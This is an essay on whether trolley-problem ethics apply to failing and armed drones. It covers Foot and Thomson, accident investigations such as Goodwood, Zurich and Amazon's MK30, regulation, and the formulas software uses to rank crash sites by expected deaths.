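# The Trolley Problem and Autonomous Drones: Can a Machine Be Given the Choice of Whom to Harm?

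## What is the trolley problem, and what does it ask of a drone?

The trolley problem is a puzzle in moral philosophy about when a person may cause one death to prevent several. It is named after an imagined runaway tram (a "trolley" in American English) that will kill five people unless someone steers it onto a track where it will kill one. More generally, a trolley case is an imagined choice in which some people will certainly die and the chooser can only decide who. Such cases now come up in arguments about drones, which are aircraft with no one on board. A drone that fails over a town has to come down somewhere, and a bystander may be next to an armed drone's target. The problem has involved aircraft from the start, because the tram began as a substitute for a crashing aeroplane.

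### The pilot, the driver and the judge

In *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect*, the British philosopher Philippa Foot (1967) asked when people may harm some to benefit others. She compared two cases. In one, rioters threaten bloody revenge on part of the community unless they are given a culprit for a crime. The real culprit is unknown, and a judge can stop the bloodshed only by framing an innocent person and having that person executed. In the other, the pilot of a crashing aeroplane has to decide whether to steer away from a crowded area towards a less populated one.

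After one sentence, Foot replaced the pilot with the driver of a runaway tram, to make the parallel with the judge as close as possible. A plane crash in either area might kill many people, a few, or nobody, but the tram will kill anyone on the track it enters. The driver can only steer from one narrow track to another, and five men are working on the first and one on the second. Foot also gave the rioters five hostages, so that both cases exchange one life for five. The question is why we say without hesitation that the driver should take the emptier track, while most of us would be appalled at a judge who framed an innocent person to save the hostages.

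The corruption of justice does not explain why the judge's act horrifies us, because we are also horrified by Foot's example of a private individual who kills an innocent person and passes the victim off as the criminal.

Her first candidate is the doctrine of double effect, a principle from Catholic moral thought that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* traces to Thomas Aquinas's discussion of self-defence. The doctrine distinguishes what people intend, which includes both their ends and their chosen means, from what they merely foresee. It holds that people may sometimes cause a harm they foresee, even when it would be wrong to intend it. The driver foresees the death of the man on the second track but does not need it to happen, and would be glad if he escaped. The judge, however, intends the innocent person's death, because only the execution will satisfy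 the mob.

The word "sometimes" matters because the usual formulations, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets them out, also require that the act not be wrong in itself, that the harm not be the means to the good result, and that the reason for acting be serious enough to match the harm. Many add a duty to look for less harmful alternatives. Foot gives the example of merchants who sold cooking oil they knew to be poisonous, and who were murderers even though they did not want their customers to die.

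Foot then makes a point that matters for a falling drone: in real life, it would hardly ever be certain that the man on the track would die. He might find a foothold on the tunnel wall and cling on while the tram went past, and the driver would not then get down and kill him with a crowbar. The judge's plan, however, requires the victim's death, so if he proves hard to hang, the judge must kill him some other way. An intended death therefore counts as certain when weighing the options, while a foreseen death is usually only a risk. Foot grants that this difference is of great importance in an uncertain world, but she sets it aside to ask whether aiming at a death is worse in itself when the odds are the same. She treats the deaths in trolley cases as certain to isolate that question, not to describe real accidents.

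Foot had once found the argument for double effect conclusive, but by 1967 she preferred an explanation based on two kinds of duty, a negative duty not to injure people and a positive duty to help them. She argues that the negative duty is generally stricter, so although letting strangers starve is bad, sending them poisoned food is worse. The driver has a negative duty to the five men and to the one, and cannot keep both, so the rational course is to do the least injury possible. The judge has a positive duty to rescue the hostages, but can do so only by breaking a negative duty to the person in the dock. Because the driver will injure someone whatever happens and the judge will not, we cannot infer what the judge may do from what the driver may do.

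The two explanations give the same verdicts so far, so Foot imagines a case where they differ. Five hospital patients will die unless the hospital makes a certain gas, but making it will release lethal fumes into the room of a sixth patient, whom nobody can move. The sixth patient's death would be a side effect that helps no one, so double effect implies that making the gas is like giving a scarce drug to five people instead of one. Foot thinks the two cases are plainly different, because the hospital would be injuring one person to help others. She concludes that we object to this, and that intention plays only a subsidiary part.

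This is a strong argument against treating double effect as a complete explanation, but it leaves questions open. Foot does not claim that injuring one person to help others is always wrong, however many would be helped, and she allows that it may matter whether the victim was involved in the danger. Elizabeth Anscombe, replying in the same issue, disputed Foot's reliance on numbers. She saw nothing wrong with giving all of a scarce drug to one patient while five others died, since none of the five could say that the doctor owed it to them. But her objection concerns how help is distributed, so it does not apply to the driver, who is choosing how many people to run over.

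### What Thomson changed

For Foot, the driver's case was the easy half of the comparison. *The Trolley Problem*, by the American philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson (1985), changes that case by having the driver faint. A bystander sees the trolley heading for the five and can throw a switch to send it towards the one. Unlike the driver, a bystander who does nothing kills no one and only lets five people die, whereas a bystander who throws the switch kills one. By Foot's reasoning, the negative duty should take priority and the trolley should go straight on. Thomson thought it obvious enough that the bystander may turn it, and if she is right, Foot's distinction cannot explain why.

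In her footbridge case, one person would still die to save five, but by a different method. You are standing on a bridge over the track, and the only thing heavy enough to stop the trolley is the large man beside you. Everyone Thomson asked said that you may not push him. Double effect explains this pair of cases rather well, since the man's body is the means of stopping the trolley, whereas hitting the worker on the side track does nothing to save the five. Thomson was unconvinced because of a variant in which the side track loops back towards the five, so that the trolley will reach them unless the one man's body stops it. There the bystander does need the trolley to hit the man, but Thomson thought the bystander may still turn it, because she could not believe that an extra bit of track made a major moral difference.

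Her own solution has two parts. The bystander makes something that already threatens five people threaten one instead, and turning a trolley doesn't in itself infringe anyone's rights. Pushing a man off a bridge does infringe his rights, even if the trolley then misses him.

Thomson later gave up her judgement that the bystander may turn the trolley. *Murderer At The Switch* (Mahon, 2021) traces her thinking from a first version of the case in 1976, with a passenger in place of the bystander, to a 2008 article in which she decided that the bystander must not turn it. Her argument, as reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm*, gives the bystander a third option of turning the trolley onto himself. Few of us would do that, and she argued that if we would not sacrifice ourselves, we may not sacrifice a stranger, just as we may not steal a wallet to give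 to charity. William FitzPatrick replied that morality cannot demand such extreme self-sacrifice, and that the reasons for minimising harm remain compelling even so. The dispute is still open, but it concerns the bystander rather than the driver. Thomson returned to Foot's view that negative duties outweigh positive ones, under which the driver may steer towards the one.

### The failing drone and the armed drone

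A remote pilot or software can fly a drone, but commonly they share the work. A person decides where the aircraft should go, and the software keeps it in the air. Using readings from sensors such as gyroscopes and a satellite-positioning receiver, the software adjusts the rotor speed or the angle of the moving surfaces on the wings and tail many times a second. It can hold a height, follow a route and carry out responses that engineers set in advance, such as flying home when the radio link drops or landing when the battery runs low. On an armed drone, software may also keep a camera on a moving vehicle or guide a missile after launch, while a person decides whether to fire. Once someone activates an autonomous weapon, it selects and attacks targets without further human action. Software can make a "choice" in any of these cases without deliberating. When it chooses a landing place, for example,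 it applies instructions or a numerical ranking that people wrote or produced by training the software on examples.

With that in mind, the trolley problem puts two separate questions to drones.

One question is where a failing civil drone should come down. This is the pilot case that Foot set aside, with the pilot no longer on board. The drone is already a danger to people on the ground, and its builders and operators are answerable for what it hits. They are still answerable if they let it drop straight down, since, as Thomson pointed out, a driver can run over five people by just sitting there. If every available landing place has someone in it, the operator's negative duties conflict, and on Foot's account the operator should do the least injury. Double effect gives no reason to object, since nobody intends to hit the person underneath. The two explanations therefore agree about the civil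 case, provided that it has the form of a trolley case, which many critics deny.

The answer is less certain when the falling drone belongs to someone else. A police unit that took control of a stranger's drone and steered it away from a crowd would be in the position of the bystander, and it is disputed whether the bystander may divert the trolley. Britain faced a roughly similar decision in 1944, when Germany was launching pilotless V1 flying bombs at central London. Most were landing a few miles to the south, but the Germans did not know it. *Would You Kill the Fat Man?* (Edmonds, 2014) describes how double agents sent false reports so that the Germans would not correct their aim and might even shorten it. The bombs would then fall where fewer people lived, but they would endanger different people. Herbert Morrison, the minister for home security, was uneasy about politicians deciding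 who would live and who would die, but Winston Churchill overruled him. A scientific adviser estimated that the deception may have saved as many as 10,000 lives, though historians dispute whether it worked.

The other question is whether an armed drone should strike when a bystander is at risk. The Guardian's *The trolley problem* illustrates it with the 2015 film *Eye in the Sky*, in which a military team is about to bomb a terrorist cell that is preparing to kill hundreds of people, and then sees a girl selling bread within the blast radius. As in the tram case, one life is set against many, but here the drone is working properly. If the team holds fire, its aircraft hurts nobody, and the terrorists are responsible for any later deaths. The team is weighing a positive duty to protect the public against a negative duty not to injure the girl, so she is much closer to the sixth patient in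 Foot's hospital than to the man on the track. Thomson's 1985 solution would not justify the strike either, because a missile is a new threat to the girl, not an existing one diverted towards her.

Foot's preferred account gives a serious objection to the strike, though perhaps not a decisive one, because she thought that what we would be prepared to do when a great many lives were at stake was "another matter". Double effect is more permissive. Its standard military illustration contrasts a bomber who kills civilians to break the enemy's morale with one who attacks a military target and foresees that civilians nearby will die. According to Edmonds, tutors at West Point, the United States military academy, use trolley cases to teach all cadets this contrast.

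Most people who consider the two bombers condemn the first and excuse the second. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that the second verdict gets too little scrutiny, because the usual story never mentions any duty to warn civilians or move them out of the way. It also endorses Michael Walzer's argument that attackers must be willing to accept some extra risk themselves, or give up some of the benefit, to reduce the harm they foresee. For the team in the film, that might mean waiting for the girl to sell her bread and leave, at the risk that the terrorists leave first. The tram driver has no such option, and no one on the tracks is a target. The team, however, intends to kill the members of the cell, so it has to ask whether the law of war allows it to attack them at all.

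## Does a failing drone ever face a trolley problem?

The pilot in Foot's first example could still steer the aeroplane. A failing civil drone is in the same position only if it can still steer and there are people everywhere it could come down. Those conditions rarely hold together, because a drone that can still steer can usually reach empty ground.

### How much steering is left

A multirotor, a drone with four or more upward-facing propellers, stays up and turns by changing the speed of each propeller, so without power it falls. A fall from 100 metres takes about four and a half seconds, or a little longer with air resistance, and the drone keeps moving in the direction it was flying. A fixed-wing drone gets its lift from air flowing over its wings, so it can glide when its motor stops. If it moves ten metres forward for every metre of height it loses, it can reach ground a kilometre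 away when it starts from 100 metres up. At 15 metres per second, that leaves about a minute to pick a place to land.

The drone's remaining options also depend on which part has failed. If only the radio link drops, the software can keep the drone flying until the battery runs low or take it home by satellite positioning. A low battery is also a slow failure, so the software can turn the drone back while there is charge to spare, but the area within reach shrinks minute by minute. When the charge is gone, a multirotor falls, whereas a fixed-wing drone can still glide if a small reserve battery powers its controls.

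A dead motor turns a single-engined fixed-wing drone into a glider. On a multirotor, the effect depends on the number of propellers. According to *Final Report No. 2390* by the STSB, Switzerland's transport accident investigators, a conventional quadcopter (four propellers) that loses one must release a parachute or crash. A hexacopter (six) with enough spare power can land, or even fly home, after losing two that are not next to each other. If each motor fails once in 1,600 hours on average, the STSB puts the chance of a total propulsion failure at 1 in 400 per flying hour for the quadcopter and about 1 in 85,000 for the hexacopter. These figures are rough because they treat failures as independent, though one bird could break two propellers, and count every double failure as a crash.

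When satellite positioning fails, the drone can still manoeuvre, but its software cannot reliably determine its position. Gyroscopes keep a multirotor level and it can descend under power, but the wind will push it sideways unless a camera or a watching pilot corrects the drift. A fixed-wing drone cannot hover, so it keeps moving while the signal is out, and the error in its estimated position grows.

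In a total loss of control, neither a multirotor nor a fixed-wing drone can steer. The flight computer may have lost power, for example, or the sensors may no longer show which way is up. A multirotor then tumbles or flies on at its last setting, and a fixed-wing drone may spiral down or fly on until its battery runs out. A parachute slows the descent, but the wind determines where the drone lands.

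Designers usually arrange the fallbacks so the drone gives up control as late as possible. It first tries to return to its starting point. If that is too far, it heads for a landing site the operator has prepared along the route. If it cannot reach one, it lands wherever it is. A drone that can no longer fly releases its parachute, if it has one. The last resort is to cut the motors, mostly to stop a runaway aircraft from reaching a place where it could do more harm.

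Little of this involves comparing one crash site with another. Software chooses a crash site mainly when the drone has to land away from any prepared site, and then only if it can look for a clear spot instead of descending straight down. Amazon's MK30 delivery drone can do this. According to FLYING's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas*, when the drone meets an unexpected obstacle or suffers several failures, it switches from forward to vertical flight, scans its surroundings and lands where the ground looks clear.

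### Goodwood, Zurich and the Amazon crashes

On 4 July 2019 a pilot lost control of a 95-kilogram drone 65 seconds after take-off, in front of about 200 guests at Goodwood Aerodrome in southern England. The drone was a three-quarter-size model of a planned racing aircraft. Britain's Air Accidents Investigation Branch reconstructed the flight from video in *Alauda Airspeeder Mk II* (2021) and found the drone poorly designed and built. It had no satellite positioning and could not fly itself home. Whenever the radio link dropped, its software levelled the aircraft and held the last throttle setting, which was high enough to make it climb. A colleague beside the pilot tried to stop the motors with a separate radio "kill switch", but it did not work. The drone rose to about 8,000 feet, into airspace where airliners wait to land at Gatwick, before its battery ran down. It fell into a wheat field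 on the edge of Chichester, 40 metres from occupied houses.

The drone drifted on a light wind until its battery ran out, and it fell in a wheat field that nobody had chosen. But under the operator's manual, a spotter was supposed to cut the motors once the drone was "over clear ground" if the pilot could not restore the link. With a working switch, the spotter could have decided when to drop the drone, and so roughly where it landed.

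There would have been very little time to act. A drone flying at the permitted height of 20 metres and speed of 11 metres per second would have hit the ground two seconds after its motors stopped, 22 metres further on. To keep it within the 45-metre buffer on the spectators' side, the spotter would have had to react within 2.1 seconds. But the spotter would not have faced a dilemma, because the safety plan required everyone to stay clear of the flying area.

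Eight weeks earlier, a quadcopter that Swiss Post used to transport medical samples had crashed in a wood in Zurich, about 50 metres from a group of children and their two kindergarten teachers. The American company Matternet built and operated the drone, which was flying back empty after a delivery. Less than a minute after take-off, its motion sensors began to register violent vibration, for reasons the STSB could not establish. The software ran two parallel calculations of how the drone was moving. When the two diverged too far, the software had no third calculation to show which was wrong, so it released the parachute and stopped the motors. The parachute line snapped on a sharp metal edge and the drone fell about 100 metres.

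Here software did make the decisive move, but it was triggered by a disagreement between sensors, regardless of what was underneath. The flight director, monitoring remotely, had seen nothing wrong and lost control once the motors stopped. The children could not have moved out of the way in time, because nobody near the crash heard the alarm meant to warn them. A working parachute would have protected them better, but it would not have given anyone a choice. At the manufacturer's descent rate of 3 to 5 metres per second, the drone would have taken 20 to 33 seconds to come down, and that day's wind of about 3 metres per second would have carried it about 60 to 100 metres.

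A nearly identical drone had parachuted into Lake Zurich in January 2019, after a short circuit cut the power to its satellite receiver. IPC's *Swiss Post to resume drone flights for medical services* (2019) reported that the safety mechanisms had "worked flawlessly". The STSB, however, noted that the drone had still been flying steadily and could in principle have landed under power, so it could still be steered when the emergency system released the parachute. The STSB recommended that Matternet's drones attempt a controlled end to the flight before releasing the parachute.

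Amazon's crashes mostly began with an obstacle. On 1 October 2025, two MK30s hit the boom of a mobile crane in Tolleson, Arizona. Staff had scanned the area from a rooftop at about 6:58 a.m. and found no obstacles, according to the federal investigators' text in NTSB Reports' *October 1, 2025 · Amazon Com Services MK30 · N579PA* (2025). Between 7:30 and 8:00, the crane was raised to about 197 feet beside a route that the drones flew at about 200 feet. The first drone hit it at 9:49, and the second hit it while the crane operator was still looking at the damage. The first drone's recorded track runs east at the planned height until the data stop, about 150 feet short of the crane. Nobody was hurt, and nothing in the account suggests that the software or a person chose where to crash.

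Some drones crashed even though no part had failed. *Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Before Drone Crashes* (Claims Journal, 2025) reports that two MK30s cut power to all six propellers at 217 and 183 feet during tests in Oregon in December 2024. FLYING attributes both crashes to false altitude readings during a test of new software. Both drones could have flown on or landed normally if their software had not shut down the motors.

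Two collisions with cables come closer to a choice of where to crash. In Waco, Texas, in November 2025, an MK30 clipped an internet cable as it climbed away from a delivery, damaged its propellers and then made one of Amazon's emergency landings without hurting anyone. On 20 November 2026, another MK30 hit a fibre-optic cable in Huntington Woods, near Detroit, and lost a propeller. According to The Machine Record's *An Amazon Prime Air delivery drone struck a fiber-optic cable and crashed*, it came down on the roof of a neighbour's garage or shed and got caught in power lines, again without injuries. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) is investigating, and it is not yet known whether the software steered towards that roof. It would have had little time to do so, because a drone that loses its lift eight metres up reaches the ground in about 1.3 seconds.

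None of these accounts describes a person or a program deciding between two groups of people. They are a skewed sample, though, because a drone that lands on clear ground seldom gets a full investigation. The US National Transportation Safety Board, for example, declined to examine the Waco landing, calling it a "non-action event". Successful crash-site choices are probably more common than accident reports suggest, but most will have been choices of empty ground.

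### Keeping people out from underneath

Aviation authorities mostly try to keep people away from anywhere a drone could fall. At Goodwood, Britain's Civil Aviation Authority limited the drone's height and speed so that, if its motors stopped, it would hit the ground before it reached the spectators. The plan relied on a working kill switch and on an operator who kept to the limits. According to the AAIB, the drone averaged 12.9 metres per second during the display and reached 25, more than twice the permitted speed, and flew parts of two passes inside the safety buffer.

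Switzerland and the European Union apply similar reasoning through the Specific Operations Risk Assessment, or SORA, a method drawn up by an international group of aviation authorities. It covers flights that are too risky for the basic rules but do not need the full certification required for crewed aircraft. The operator first works out a risk score from the size of the drone and the number of people under the planned route. Flying over fewer people or making an impact less harmful lowers the score. The higher the remaining score, the more evidence of reliability the authority demands. After the Zurich crash, the Swiss aviation office used SORA to approve Matternet's flights again, with an independent check of the parachute system.

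SORA gives credit for a parachute because it reduces the energy that a person on the ground would absorb, but the amount of protection is disputed. The STSB calculated that the Zurich drone, even unloaded and under an open parachute, would have landed with about 118 joules of energy. Many institutions treat 80 joules as the threshold for a fatal injury, and the American limits for flying over people are roughly 15 and 34 joules. However, according to the STSB's page on its impact-energy recommendation, the 80-joule figure comes from research on penetrating, high-velocity injuries, so it may not accurately predict the harm from a blunt, slowly falling drone.

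The United States still has no general rule for routine drone flights beyond the pilot's sight, and companies such as Amazon fly under individual exemptions. The FAA proposed such a rule, Part 108, on 7 August 2025, and the law gave it 16 months to issue the final version. The text had been with a White House review office since 10 July (Ryan, *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*, 2026), and the rule was still under review when the 7 December deadline passed (Ryan, *FAA Misses Congressional Deadline for Part 108 Rule*, 2026).

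The proposal classifies the ground by population density, but recent arguments have been more about collisions in the air. It would require some crewed aircraft that do not broadcast their position to give way to drones, except in certain places, including the most densely populated areas. The FAA reopened public comment on that requirement in January 2026. A later report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found gaps in the FAA's planning for collision avoidance.

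Rules of this kind make crash-site dilemmas rarer, but they also move part of the choice to an earlier stage, when someone plans the delivery routes and decides which streets will have drones overhead every day and which will have none. Nobody living under a route is certain to be hit, and most never will be, but over many flights the route largely determines who bears the risk.

### The argument that began with cars

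Philosophers and engineers had already argued about such dilemmas for self-driving cars. In a typical example, a car is approaching a tunnel when a child runs into the road. The car cannot stop in time, so it will either hit the child or swerve into the tunnel entrance and kill its passenger.

Goodall (2016), in *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management*, sets out the usual objections to such stories. Real cars have more than two options. The car in the story might swerve as far as it could without touching the wall, which might let the child get mostly clear. Its sensors are also uncertain, and might indicate with 90% confidence that there is a pedestrian on the pavement ahead, with a 70% chance that she will step out. Experts can predict the results of only the most catastrophic crashes, and most drivers will never be in a fatal collision.

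Goodall accepts much of this but still considers ethics relevant to driving. How much room a car leaves when it passes a pedestrian is already an ethical choice, because over millions of journeys a small difference in risk affects who gets hurt. Goodall recommends risk management instead, in which the software multiplies the severity of each possible outcome by its probability and compares the totals.

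Roff (2018), in *The folly of trolleys*, objects to the idea of a single moment of decision. Roff expects self-driving cars to rely on a mathematical model called a partially observed Markov decision process, which describes a system that must act again and again without knowing the exact state of its surroundings. The system keeps a "belief", which is a probability for each state that the world might be in. After every action it receives new sensor readings and updates the belief. Its "policy" is the rule that assigns an action to each belief, and the best policy has the highest expected value of

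r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where each r is the reward at one step and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Nothing in this model corresponds to a bystander with a hand on a switch. There is a long series of small adjustments, each made with incomplete information.

Roff adds that software that learns by trial and error would have to go through trolley cases hundreds or thousands of times, and that engineers would first have to tell it which answer was right. Engineers cannot get that answer from calculation alone. Such learning also requires many mistakes. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University, for example, let a flying robot crash more than 11,500 times while it learned to navigate.

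Basl and Behrends (2020), in *Why Everyone Has It Wrong About the Ethics of Autonomous Vehicles*, give less weight to the complaint about uncertainty, since anyone can write a trolley case in which the switch has only an 80% chance of working. Their own objection concerns what designers actually decide. Suppose that two programmers both want to save as many lives as possible. One argues that training the car on unavoidable crashes would make it slightly worse at ordinary driving, and so cause more crashes overall. If that is correct, they should leave those cases out of the training, even if the car will then occasionally veer into five people instead of one. They would still be following the principle that the trolley case supported, but applying it to everything the car does rather than to a single crash.

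Defenders of trolley cases usually say that the cases were never meant to be realistic. Patrick Lin, whom Roff quotes, says that they isolate assumptions a designer might otherwise overlook, such as whether numbers matter and whether killing is worse than letting die. Geoff Keeling likewise argues that idealised cases bring out the values that any rule for handling risk must contain. Goodall gives an improbable example that exposes a flaw in a rule that would otherwise seem reasonable. A car has to hit one of two motorcyclists, only one of whom is wearing a helmet. Software that simply minimised harm would always hit the one with the helmet, who is more likely to survive, and many people would find that unfair.

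Defenders of trolley cases do not have to claim that every detail carries over to real crashes. According to Basl and Behrends, Sven Nyholm and Jilles Smids point out that trolley cases leave out uncertainty and legal and moral responsibility, which designers have to deal with.

Roff and Lin are closer than they sound. Roff wants scrutiny of the goals and rewards that engineers give their systems, and Lin wants help in choosing them. In a worked example from a Google patent that Goodall discusses, hitting a pedestrian carries a penalty of 100,000, being hit by an oncoming vehicle 20,000, and losing a useful camera view 10. These figures are only illustrative, but any system of this type needs such numbers, and crash data can't show how much worse one harm is than another. The two sides still disagree about whether imagined dilemmas are a good way to find out.

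### What changes without a passenger

Delivery drones strengthen the critics' case because they carry no passengers. Much of the disagreement about cars concerns the passenger, and surveys that Goodall cites found people sharply divided over how much danger passengers should accept to protect pedestrians. A drone's operator can crash it into a lake or a tree and lose only the aircraft and its cargo, so there is an option that harms no one far more often than with a car.

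That freedom has limits. A car in trouble can usually brake to a halt, but a drone cannot stay in the air for long, and even if the operator is willing to lose it, it still has to come down somewhere. Cutting the motors above a crowd would sacrifice the drone but endanger the people below. Operators may also be reluctant to lose an expensive machine, and may design it to fly home on a failing battery when landing early in a field would be safer for everyone below. Under Foot's account of negative duties, the operator must not injure people, and the price of a drone does not justify exposing them to a greater risk.

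The complaint about certainty also applies to drones. A drone under a parachute may drift 100 metres, and people move about, so even a landing in an occupied street may hit nobody. The complaint about a single moment applies too. Matternet had made the important decisions long before the Zurich drone fell, when it chose software that could compare only two calculations and linked the parachute to a disagreement between them. Changing that trigger would involve the kind of trade-off that Basl and Behrends describe, since a sensitive trigger will bring down drones that could have landed and an insensitive one will leave some uncontrolled aircraft in the air.

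Their point about training is weaker here because the Zurich drone's emergency response was an explicit instruction, which engineers could rewrite without making the drone worse at normal flight. Training matters more for a system like Amazon's, which has to recognise clear ground. Amazon tests it with simulated failures, blocked landing zones and fog.

In some cases, though, the drone can steer but cannot reach anywhere empty. Suppose a fixed-wing drone loses its motor 60 metres above a street festival. If it glides ten metres forward for each metre of height it loses, it can travel about 600 metres, which takes 40 seconds at 15 metres per second. Within that distance there are packed streets, a car park with a few people walking across it, and rows of houses. This isn't a trolley case as Foot or Thomson described it, because no one's death is certain and there are many possible landing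 points. But every option puts somebody at risk, and the software's choice of where to land will reflect some ranking of those risks.

Such cases may be very rare for any one drone and still happen regularly across a large fleet. Amazon aims to make 500 million drone deliveries a year by 2030, according to FLYING. If one flight in ten million led to such a case, there would be 50 a year. Nobody knows the true rate, and limits on flying over crowds should keep it low, but operators and regulators would have to treat 50 cases a year as a practical problem.

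Goodall's example of the motorcyclists is more helpful for the drone over the festival than the critics' objections might suggest. A roof gives the people under it some protection, much as a helmet protects a rider, so a rule that counted only likely injuries would tend to send failing drones towards houses and away from people in the open. Each of those decisions might be defensible, but together they would make homes the regular crash site for other people's drones without the residents' agreement.

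## How does software work out which crash site is least dangerous?

A drone gliding down over a street festival may have 40 seconds to find and reach the place where its crash would do least harm. Engineers have published several programs for this, and most follow the same sequence. The software detects the failure, works out which ground the drone can still reach, and estimates how many people are at each site and how likely a strike is to kill one of them. It then picks the site with the lowest total risk and flies there. A laptop can do the arithmetic in a fraction of a second, but finding out where people are is much harder.

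### Which ground can the drone still reach?

In *Ground Impact and Hazard Mitigation for Safer UAV Flight Response* (2018), Poissant, Castano and Xu describe a software module they developed at the University of Maryland and tested on a simulated 1.2-kilogram fixed-wing drone. The module detects failures by comparing readings such as speed, thrust and angle with the ranges expected in normal flight. A value outside its range points to a particular fault. For example, a drop in thrust suggests a dead engine.

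The fault determines the drone's footprint, which is all the ground it can still glide to. Turning uses up height, so the software subtracts that loss before it works out how far the drone can go in a straight line:

distance = (height − height lost in the turn) × forward speed ÷ sink rate

A drone with the same ten-to-one glide as before, flying at 20 metres per second and banking at 45 degrees, turns in a circle with a radius of about 41 metres. It loses about 18 metres of height when reversing direction. From 100 metres up, it can therefore glide one kilometre straight ahead but only about 820 metres behind. From 15 metres up, it would hit the ground before it finished the turn. The module repeats this calculation for every heading and discards any turn that needs more height than the drone has.

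If the rudder and ailerons, the surfaces that steer the drone, stick near their neutral position, the footprint shrinks to a straight line ahead. The software can still choose a point along that line by raising or lowering the drone's nose. A wrong diagnosis could therefore be dangerous, because software that detected only the engine failure might aim for a field off to one side that the drone could not reach.

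The Maryland equations also leave out wind. A one-kilometre glide at 20 metres per second takes 50 seconds, so a steady wind of 5 metres per second would shift the whole footprint 250 metres.

A multirotor with working motors is limited by its battery instead. *Emergency Flight Planning for an Energy-Constrained Multicopter* (2016), by Ella Atkins, Alec Ten Harmsel and Isaac Olson, describes a planner for a quadcopter that runs unexpectedly low on charge. The planner estimates how far the drone can fly on its remaining charge and searches only within that range.

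When nobody can steer a drone, software can only estimate where the drone will fall. *Quantifying Risk of Ground Impact Fatalities for Small Unmanned Aircraft* (la Cour-Harbo, 2018) describes a Danish method that gives every patch of ground a probability of impact, which depends on the type of failure and the wind. In an example with a 16-kilogram drone flying at about 100 metres, the drone lands 50 to 100 metres ahead if it loses a wing and 1,000 to 1,500 metres ahead if it glides without control.

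### The formula for expected deaths

The software can now compare the sites within reach by their expected deaths, which is the number of deaths each outcome would bring, weighted by its probability and added up. In its basic form the formula is:

expected deaths = casualty area × people per square metre × share of people in the open × chance that a strike kills

The casualty area is the patch of ground within which the falling drone would strike a person. It is larger than the drone, because people take up space and because a drone that comes in at a shallow angle can hit anyone along a strip of ground. For a risk map of Turin, Primatesta, Rizzo and la Cour-Harbo, in *Ground risk map for Unmanned Aircraft in Urban Environments*, calculated it as

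2(p + d) × h ÷ tan θ + π(p + d)²

where p is the radius of a person seen from above, d is the radius of the drone, h is the person's height and θ is the angle at which the drone meets the ground. Suppose that the person is 1.75 metres tall and that both radii are 25 centimetres. A drone that drops straight down then has a casualty area of about 0.8 square metres. At 55 degrees the area is about 2 square metres, and in a shallow ten-to-one glide it is about 18. Gliding gives the drone a choice of sites, but it also makes the drone far more likely to hit someone if the site turns out to be occupied.

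La Cour-Harbo assumed that 30% of people would be in the open for most types of descent, reasoning that people near their homes are usually indoors. The Maryland module used 100%, which is cautious. Primatesta and colleagues instead accounted for shelter by lowering the chance that a strike kills. They rated shelter from 0 for open ground to 10 for an industrial building. An impact of 250 joules has a 0.38 chance of killing at level 2 and a 0.025 chance at level 10. They warned against including shelter in both the share of people exposed and the chance of death, since the program would then count the same roof twice.

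The chance that a drone kills someone it hits depends heavily on the energy of the impact. For parachute descents, la Cour-Harbo used a scale on which 43 joules kills 1% of the people struck, 66 joules kills 10%, 114 joules kills half and 194 joules kills 90%. On that scale, the unloaded Swiss delivery drone, landing with about 118 joules under an open parachute, would kill about half the people it hit. These figures are rough, because the injury also depends on which part of the body the drone strikes and how much of the energy the body absorbs.

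Now suppose that the casualty area is 2 square metres and that a strike has a 0.5 chance of killing. One site within reach is a residential district with 4,000 people per square kilometre, or 0.004 per square metre, and a tenth of them are outdoors:

2 × 0.004 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.0004 expected deaths

The other site is a one-hectare park with 200 people in it, all in the open. A hectare is 10,000 square metres, so the density is 0.02 per square metre:

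2 × 0.02 × 1 × 0.5 = 0.02 expected deaths

The park is fifty times as dangerous. On average, one crash in 50 there would kill someone, compared with one in 2,500 in the district. But a census counts people where they live, and nobody lives in the park. A program that relied on a census map would count zero people in the park and send the drone there.

Some errors in the formula are much less serious than others. If the drone would reach both sites at the same speed and angle, its casualty area and the chance that a strike kills are the same at both, so an error in either changes both totals by the same proportion and doesn't affect the ranking. An error in the number of people present, or in how many are under a roof, can reverse the ranking.

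The software should also allow for a miss, because an empty field next to a crowd can be a worse target than an ordinary street. Suppose it aims for an empty field beside the park, with a 30% chance of coming down in the park instead. The expected deaths are 0.3 × 0.02 = 0.006, which is fifteen times the figure for the houses.

### Finding out where people are

Most of these programs start from records of where people live. For the Danish method, la Cour-Harbo took a public list of every address in the country and assigned 2.17 people to each, the average size of a household. Denmark has 3.3 million addresses but only 2.65 million households, so the method also places residents in shops and factories. La Cour-Harbo acknowledges that the map does not show where people actually are.

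Atkins ran into the same problem in Manhattan. The planner used census figures, which could not show how crowded Central Park or Times Square was at a given moment. In one simulated emergency starting from 68th Street, the planner still chose Central Park as the landing site, which is the same error as in the worked example. The paper does say that a real drone should also use cameras or other sensors to check for people near the landing site.

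The Maryland team designed its module to use a better source, LandScan USA, which estimates how many people are in each 90-metre square, including those who don't live there. It spreads census counts over smaller areas using data on land cover, slopes and coastlines. This is an improvement for a business district or a university campus, but a general estimate cannot show that a festival is on today.

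Mobile phones can give more current information. For Milan, Di Donato and Atkins, in *Evaluating Risk to People and Property for Aircraft Emergency Landing Planning* (2017), combined the census with two months of phone records from late 2013. The records covered 10,000 squares, each 235 metres across, and gave the level of calls and text messages in every ten-minute period. Phone activity falls at night even though people are still in the city, so the method gives phones more weight when the network is busy:

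share of people in a square = (1 − r) × census share + r × phone share

Here r is the total phone activity across the city divided by its usual peak for that type of day, and it cannot exceed 1. In the early morning r is small, so the estimate stays close to the census. By mid-morning the estimate follows phone activity and places more people in the city centre.

The method can underestimate a crowd when few people are using their phones. On 22 December 2013 Internazionale played Milan at the San Siro stadium. Phone activity there was high before the match, at half-time and afterwards, but during play it dropped so far that the stadium hardly stood out, though it held a huge crowd. A drone that failed during play could have received a low estimate for one of the most crowded places in the city. Di Donato and Atkins suggested that an operator could load planned events before take-off, or the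 phone company could supply "presence" data, which count the phones last connected in an area whether or not anyone is using them.

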